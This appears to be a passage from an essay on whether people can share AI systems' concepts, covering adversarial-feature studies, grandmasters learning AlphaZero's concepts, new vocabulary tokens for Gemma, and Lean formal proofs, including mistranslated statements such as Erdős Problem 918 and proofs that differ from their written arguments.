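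The new network correctly labeled about 44% of the ordinary pictures, in a test with ten classes where guessing would get 10%. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have called ordinary cats "deer". In the training set, only the changes that people couldn't see connected the label "cat" with real cats, so those changes must have carried information about cats.

A person and a network can therefore classify the same altered picture differently. The person says "bird" because of the beak and feathers, while the network outputs "cat" because of a pattern, invisible to people, that actually occurs more often in photographs of cats. They mostly agree on ordinary photographs, where the visible and invisible features point to the same answer. This agreement can hide the difference in the evidence they use until someone separates the two kinds of feature.

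Later work limits what we can conclude from this. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures in ways that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes, so some of these errors are just faults. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the invisible features were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. The features may therefore reflect one way of training networks more than anything every good observer needs to recognize cats.

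People also have some sensitivity to the subtle image alterations that influence models. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the picture was of something else.

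These features also seem harder for people to see than to understand. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and we can't, but we know what the markings are and can photograph them. Likewise, researchers can compute a feature that they can't recognise by looking, measure it in any picture and say which label it predicts. Developers can also push a network towards features that people can see by training it on altered pictures that keep their correct labels, though it usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

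### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a better test of whether people can acquire a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became much stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game.

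Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had also considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, whose dot product with the activations was higher at each step of the preferred continuation:

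v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse one. If AlphaZero chose its plan to increase some quantity, such as the activity of its pieces, v might point in the direction of that quantity. The researchers didn't have to specify the quantity in advance. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't.

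This produced a great many vectors, most of them useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- Teachability: they took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the copy on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- Novelty: they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a vector only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

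Out of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. But the novelty filter tests what people know only indirectly, because it depends on what AlphaZero's network represents when it processes human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that seldom appear in their games.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was given three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved a new set that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to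 them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that looks too small. For eight rises and two falls, in whole puzzles, that add up to a gain of 11, the usual calculation across concepts would give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than reported.

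The bigger problem is that the test on people had no control group. Schut and colleagues also taught the earlier copy of AlphaZero with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from them, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange, slow moves in general, but add that such experienced players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

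#### What the grandmasters learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, to tempt Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this allowed White to sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

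In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn shielding its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster called the preparatory move useful but the pawn push "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they warn that this description may be incomplete.

Grandmasters already knew every part of that description. Players have long provoked pawn moves and sacrificed queens. Schut and colleagues think the new part was how, and in which positions, AlphaZero combined these ideas. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that affect which ideas they consider. AlphaZero taught itself and seems to have acquired different priorities. So the study is evidence that people and machines can apply shared concepts differently. It is weaker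 evidence that AlphaZero has a concept made entirely of parts foreign to people.

It is also uncertain whether the grandmaster learned the concept that the vector encodes. Two correct answers out of four are consistent with many concepts, just as a finite set of sums is consistent with both plus and quus in Kripke's example. A player could have learned a similar concept that recommends the same moves. The earlier version of Schut and colleagues' paper also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently didn't learn, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards.

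### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but people who want to discuss a concept usually need a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, some to convey human concepts to models and others to convey models' concepts to people.

Hewitt and colleagues think that reusing old words encourages researchers to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that responded to whether a review was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name to remind researchers that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

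Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, so they claim less than Pierucci and colleagues do. But they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to use. For example, someone who had to define a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats.

They tried the idea on a Gemma model. They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts containing the token. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so a prompt without the new word works exactly as before. They ran three tests:

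- Length: the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the limits with ordinary wording, and did so much more often with the new word.
- Variety: Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%, after ten. With a new word for variety in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.
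- Quality: Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to requests for something "extremely" good in this new sense averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good.

The words for length and variety convey human concepts to the model. Only the word for quality is meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people, and nobody tested whether they learned anything from it. The outputs do give readers some idea of the concept. When the researchers asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in its sense, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. English can also express the concept clearly, as "what Gemma gives high marks to." The tests show that a new word can control a model, but they don't provide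 an example of a concept that people had lacked.

### Lacking a concept and being unable to learn it

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people's concepts and models' to widen as models overtake people at more tasks. That may well happen, but the chess study suggests that a gap needn't be permanent. If the grandmasters did learn something new from AlphaZero, then people can learn distinctions that only a model had used before. Pierucci and colleagues' definition depends on the concepts available to human interpreters, and people can acquire new ones, much as Kuhn did by reading Aristotle.

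The study doesn't show how many of a machine's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose the ones that looked easiest to teach. They discarded every vector that didn't help an earlier copy of AlphaZero. Most of these were probably noise or applied to only one position, but any concept too difficult for that copy would also have been discarded. The pupils were also among the best chess players alive. Hewitt and colleagues note that a new word works only for a concept within the learner's reach, and most people would learn nothing from a lesson about queen sacrifices that grandmasters find hard to follow. Like Nagel's nine-year-olds, they might know that there was something to understand without being able to understand it.

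Learning a concept is also easier than using it as the machine does. A player may fully understand the idea of provoking a pawn move to prepare a queen sacrifice and still be unable to tell whether the sacrifice works in a given position. AlphaZero checks by searching through far more continuations than a person can, and that capacity can't be taught. A player who has learned the concept could therefore look for the same thing in a position as AlphaZero, and for the same reason, but would rely on judgement where AlphaZero calculates.

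## Formal proof as a common method

In mathematics, people and machines can write out an argument so fully that a simple program can check every step. Formal proof is therefore the clearest case of agreement in rule, because human and machine arguments have to meet the same explicit standard. In chess, a grandmaster who wants to know whether AlphaZero's queen sacrifice works has to trust the program's search or repeat it.

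The idea is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a language in which every concept had its own symbol and every sound inference was a calculation. Philosophers who disagreed could then pick up their pens and say "Let us calculate." Leibniz never finished it, but Frege came closer in 1879 with his *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script"), a notation for words such as "every", "not" and "if", with rules for getting from one line to the next. He wanted no gaps between the lines, so that nobody could rely on an unstated assumption just because it seemed obvious. Explicit rules also make mistakes easier to find. In 1902, Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms of Frege's later, larger system contradicted each other.

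Machines began to work this way in the 1950s. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist the first AI program. The program proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many mathematicians and AI developers now use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Here is a complete proof in Lean that every heron is a bird, given that every heron is a wader and every wader is a bird:

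```
theorem every_heron_is_a_bird (Animal : Type)
    (Heron Wader Bird : Animal → Prop)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, Heron x → Wader x)
    (h₂ : ∀ x, Wader x → Bird x) :
    ∀ x, Heron x → Bird x :=
  fun x hx => h₂ x (h₁ x hx)
```

Everything before the last line is the statement. It introduces three properties an animal can have, names the premises h₁ and h₂, and gives the conclusion. The last line is the proof term, which is a recipe. Given any animal x and a proof hx that x is a heron, it produces a proof that x is a bird, working from the inside out:

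- h₁ x hx applies the first premise to x and hx, which gives a proof that x is a wader.
- h₂ x (h₁ x hx) applies the second premise to that result, which gives a proof that x is a bird.

A small program called the kernel checks that each part of the proof fits. The second premise needs a proof that x is a wader, which this proof provides. If someone shortened the last line to "h₂ x hx", Lean would reject it, because hx proves only that x is a heron. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the line.

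Lean's kernel carries out the step from premises to conclusion instead of adding it as another premise, so it avoids the infinite regress in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise.

Proof terms for real theorems are far too long to write by hand. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who worked on theorem proving at OpenAI, compare them to assembly code, the low-level instructions that run a computer. People and models mostly write tactics instead, which are commands that search for the proof term. A badly written tactic can waste time, but it can't make a false step count as valid, because the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps not yet proved, so a finished proof must not contain it.

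### What AI systems have proved and who has checked it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. They covered 372 groups of related results. The results came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports.

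About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries mainly about those without a Lean proof. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel hadn't endorsed the findings when International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* was published.

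Lean can't determine whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company takes responsibility for the correctness of those proofs, although a model generated the arguments. This fits Fenoglio's view that people, not models, are accountable for what models produce.

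Models prove many more statements when they can use Lean's error messages. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, reports results on a fixed set of 100. Half were research results that mathematicians had already established, and the others were mostly simple tests. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the set in a single attempt and 68% when it could run Lean and try again, while GPT-5.6 Luna proved 26.5% and 62%. Kripke thought that people count as following a rule partly because they respond to correction by their community. The models evidently respond to correction too, in this case from a program.

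AI proofs written in ordinary language are much less reliable. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind study of Erdős problems, which are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions graded in the study, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof does rule out invalid steps, but it can still answer a different question from the one intended.

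### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean wouldn't necessarily catch the equivocation in the argument about the heron on the bank. If the person translating the argument uses one symbol for "bank" throughout, Lean will accept the proof, even though no single meaning of the symbol makes both premises true. Lean will reject the proof if the translator uses one symbol for the business and another for the riverside, but the translator has to notice the ambiguity first.

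A translator can also get the logical form wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function f on a suitable set K reaches a maximum somewhere in K. Lean accepts both of these as well-formed statements:

- Correct: there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- Wrong: for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

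The second version is true of any function, since x can be y itself, so a model asked to prove it would succeed immediately without showing anything about maximums. The two versions differ in the same way as the two readings of "Every editor rejected a paper".

#### Erdős Problem 918

*Formal Conjectures* documents a real case, a problem about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no two joined vertices match. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes.

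| | Intended question | Draft formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Is there a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ vertices need **at most** ℵ₀ colours? | Is there a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ vertices need **exactly** ℵ₀ colours? |
| In Lean | `(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀` | `(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀` |

The answer to the draft question is no. If such a graph existed, any ℵ₁ of its vertices could be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. There are so many more vertices than colours that at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ vertices. No two of those vertices are joined, so they need only one colour, not ℵ₀, which is a contradiction. This proof doesn't answer the intended question, which asks for "at most ℵ₀" colours and so allows just one.

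People noticed the difference because the problem turned out to be suspiciously easy. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that searches for Lean proofs, found a trivial solution to the draft, and commenters on a website that collects Erdős's problems found one to a related version. The mistake dates to a 1969 paper in which Erdős left out the words "at most", which he and András Hajnal had included in 1968. The draft therefore matched one published wording but not the intended problem, so a proof of it would be valid but irrelevant.

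The maintainers of the collection regularly run AlphaProof and similar programs on it, and they mostly find errors in the statements when they inspect the results. They have fixed 291 so far. In 48% of these, the translator had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from details of how Lean represents mathematical objects. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition.

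Sometimes the intended question is unclear. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording of the problem was vague, and that nobody was sure whether Aristotle had proved the version Erdős meant. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. Mathematicians came to regard the problem as solved.

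### How often translations keep the meaning

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the meaning when they translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave eight systems 227 university-level statements. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models from different developers both judged it faithful. The researchers' own system, which could use Lean and other tools, produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed.

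Feedback from Lean accounted for most of that system's gain in well-formed translations, but nearly half of the gain consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning. We would expect this if a model keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it, since Lean's error messages don't show whether the meaning has changed.

Newer models seem much better at translation. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. But these figures come from one judge, and research problems are probably harder to translate than university exercises.

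Another way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), one model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the textbook, and another judges whether the result is strong enough to imply the textbook's claim. The wrong version of the extreme value theorem should fail this test, because a trivial truth doesn't imply that a maximum exists. The test can still go wrong if the translation back into English is inaccurate.

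Human review helps, but it also misses errors. Every statement in DeepMind's collection goes through human review, yet an audit of the fixed set of 100 found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these were minor changes that left the problem at least as hard, and only three weakened the claim.

It is safer to write and check the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Lean proof used the statement already in DeepMind's collection, apart from technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI couldn't have made the problem easier without someone noticing.

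### The same theorem by another route

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof that Lean checks may differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted it might conclude that the faulty argument was correct.

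Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In one step, the paper controls a function with four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean proof needs five. In another, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The Lean proof therefore supports the theorem but doesn't verify the written argument. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

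A switch of this kind can also improve the written proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof that ChatGPT drafted, and Aristotle produced Lean proofs of all the results. The human authors noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's draft had a gap. It relied on a function that was supposed to give different outputs for different inputs but didn't. They were puzzled that Lean had accepted a proof of the same result, so they translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics. Aristotle had used a modified function that worked, and they adopted it in their paper.

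The kernel checks only the finished proof, so passing the check doesn't show that two provers used the same method. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the 100 statements with 1,000 search simulations and 48.7% with 16,000. A mathematician might find the same proofs by remembering a similar problem. AlphaProof and the mathematician share a standard for finished proofs, but people still have to work to understand a proof found another way, and they need access to it. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

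### Beyond mathematics

Formal proof can help in other fields with precise definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites particle physics work that used Lean to study the stability of a model with two Higgs fields (the standard theory has one) and found an error in the literature. Lean could help because the question was what follows from the model's equations, but physicists need experiments to find out whether nature has a second Higgs field.

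Ann's argument that building a path on the bank would disturb herons would be easy to write in Lean, but people at the council would argue about whether its premises are true, and hardly anyone would dispute its logic.

Suppose Ann is 90% sure of each of her two premises. The chance that at least one is false is at most 10% + 10% = 20%, so she should be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. With ten such premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100%, so the calculation no longer sets a minimum for her confidence in the conclusion. Lean could check this arithmetic, but not whether 90% was a reasonable figure, which depends on how carefully someone looked for nests.

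Ann and the builder may also disagree about definitions. If a heron flies off when the workers arrive and comes back a minute later, Ann may say they disturbed it and the builder may say they didn't. Each could define "disturb" in Lean and correctly prove a different conclusion from the same observations. The council would still have to decide which definition suited its purpose.

A bad translation would also be harder to notice. Mathematicians doubted the draft of Problem 918 because it made a hard problem easy, but an easy proof that a path would disturb herons wouldn't surprise anyone. If Ann used a model to formalise her argument, she would have to read the definitions herself and check, for example, that "bank" still meant the riverside.
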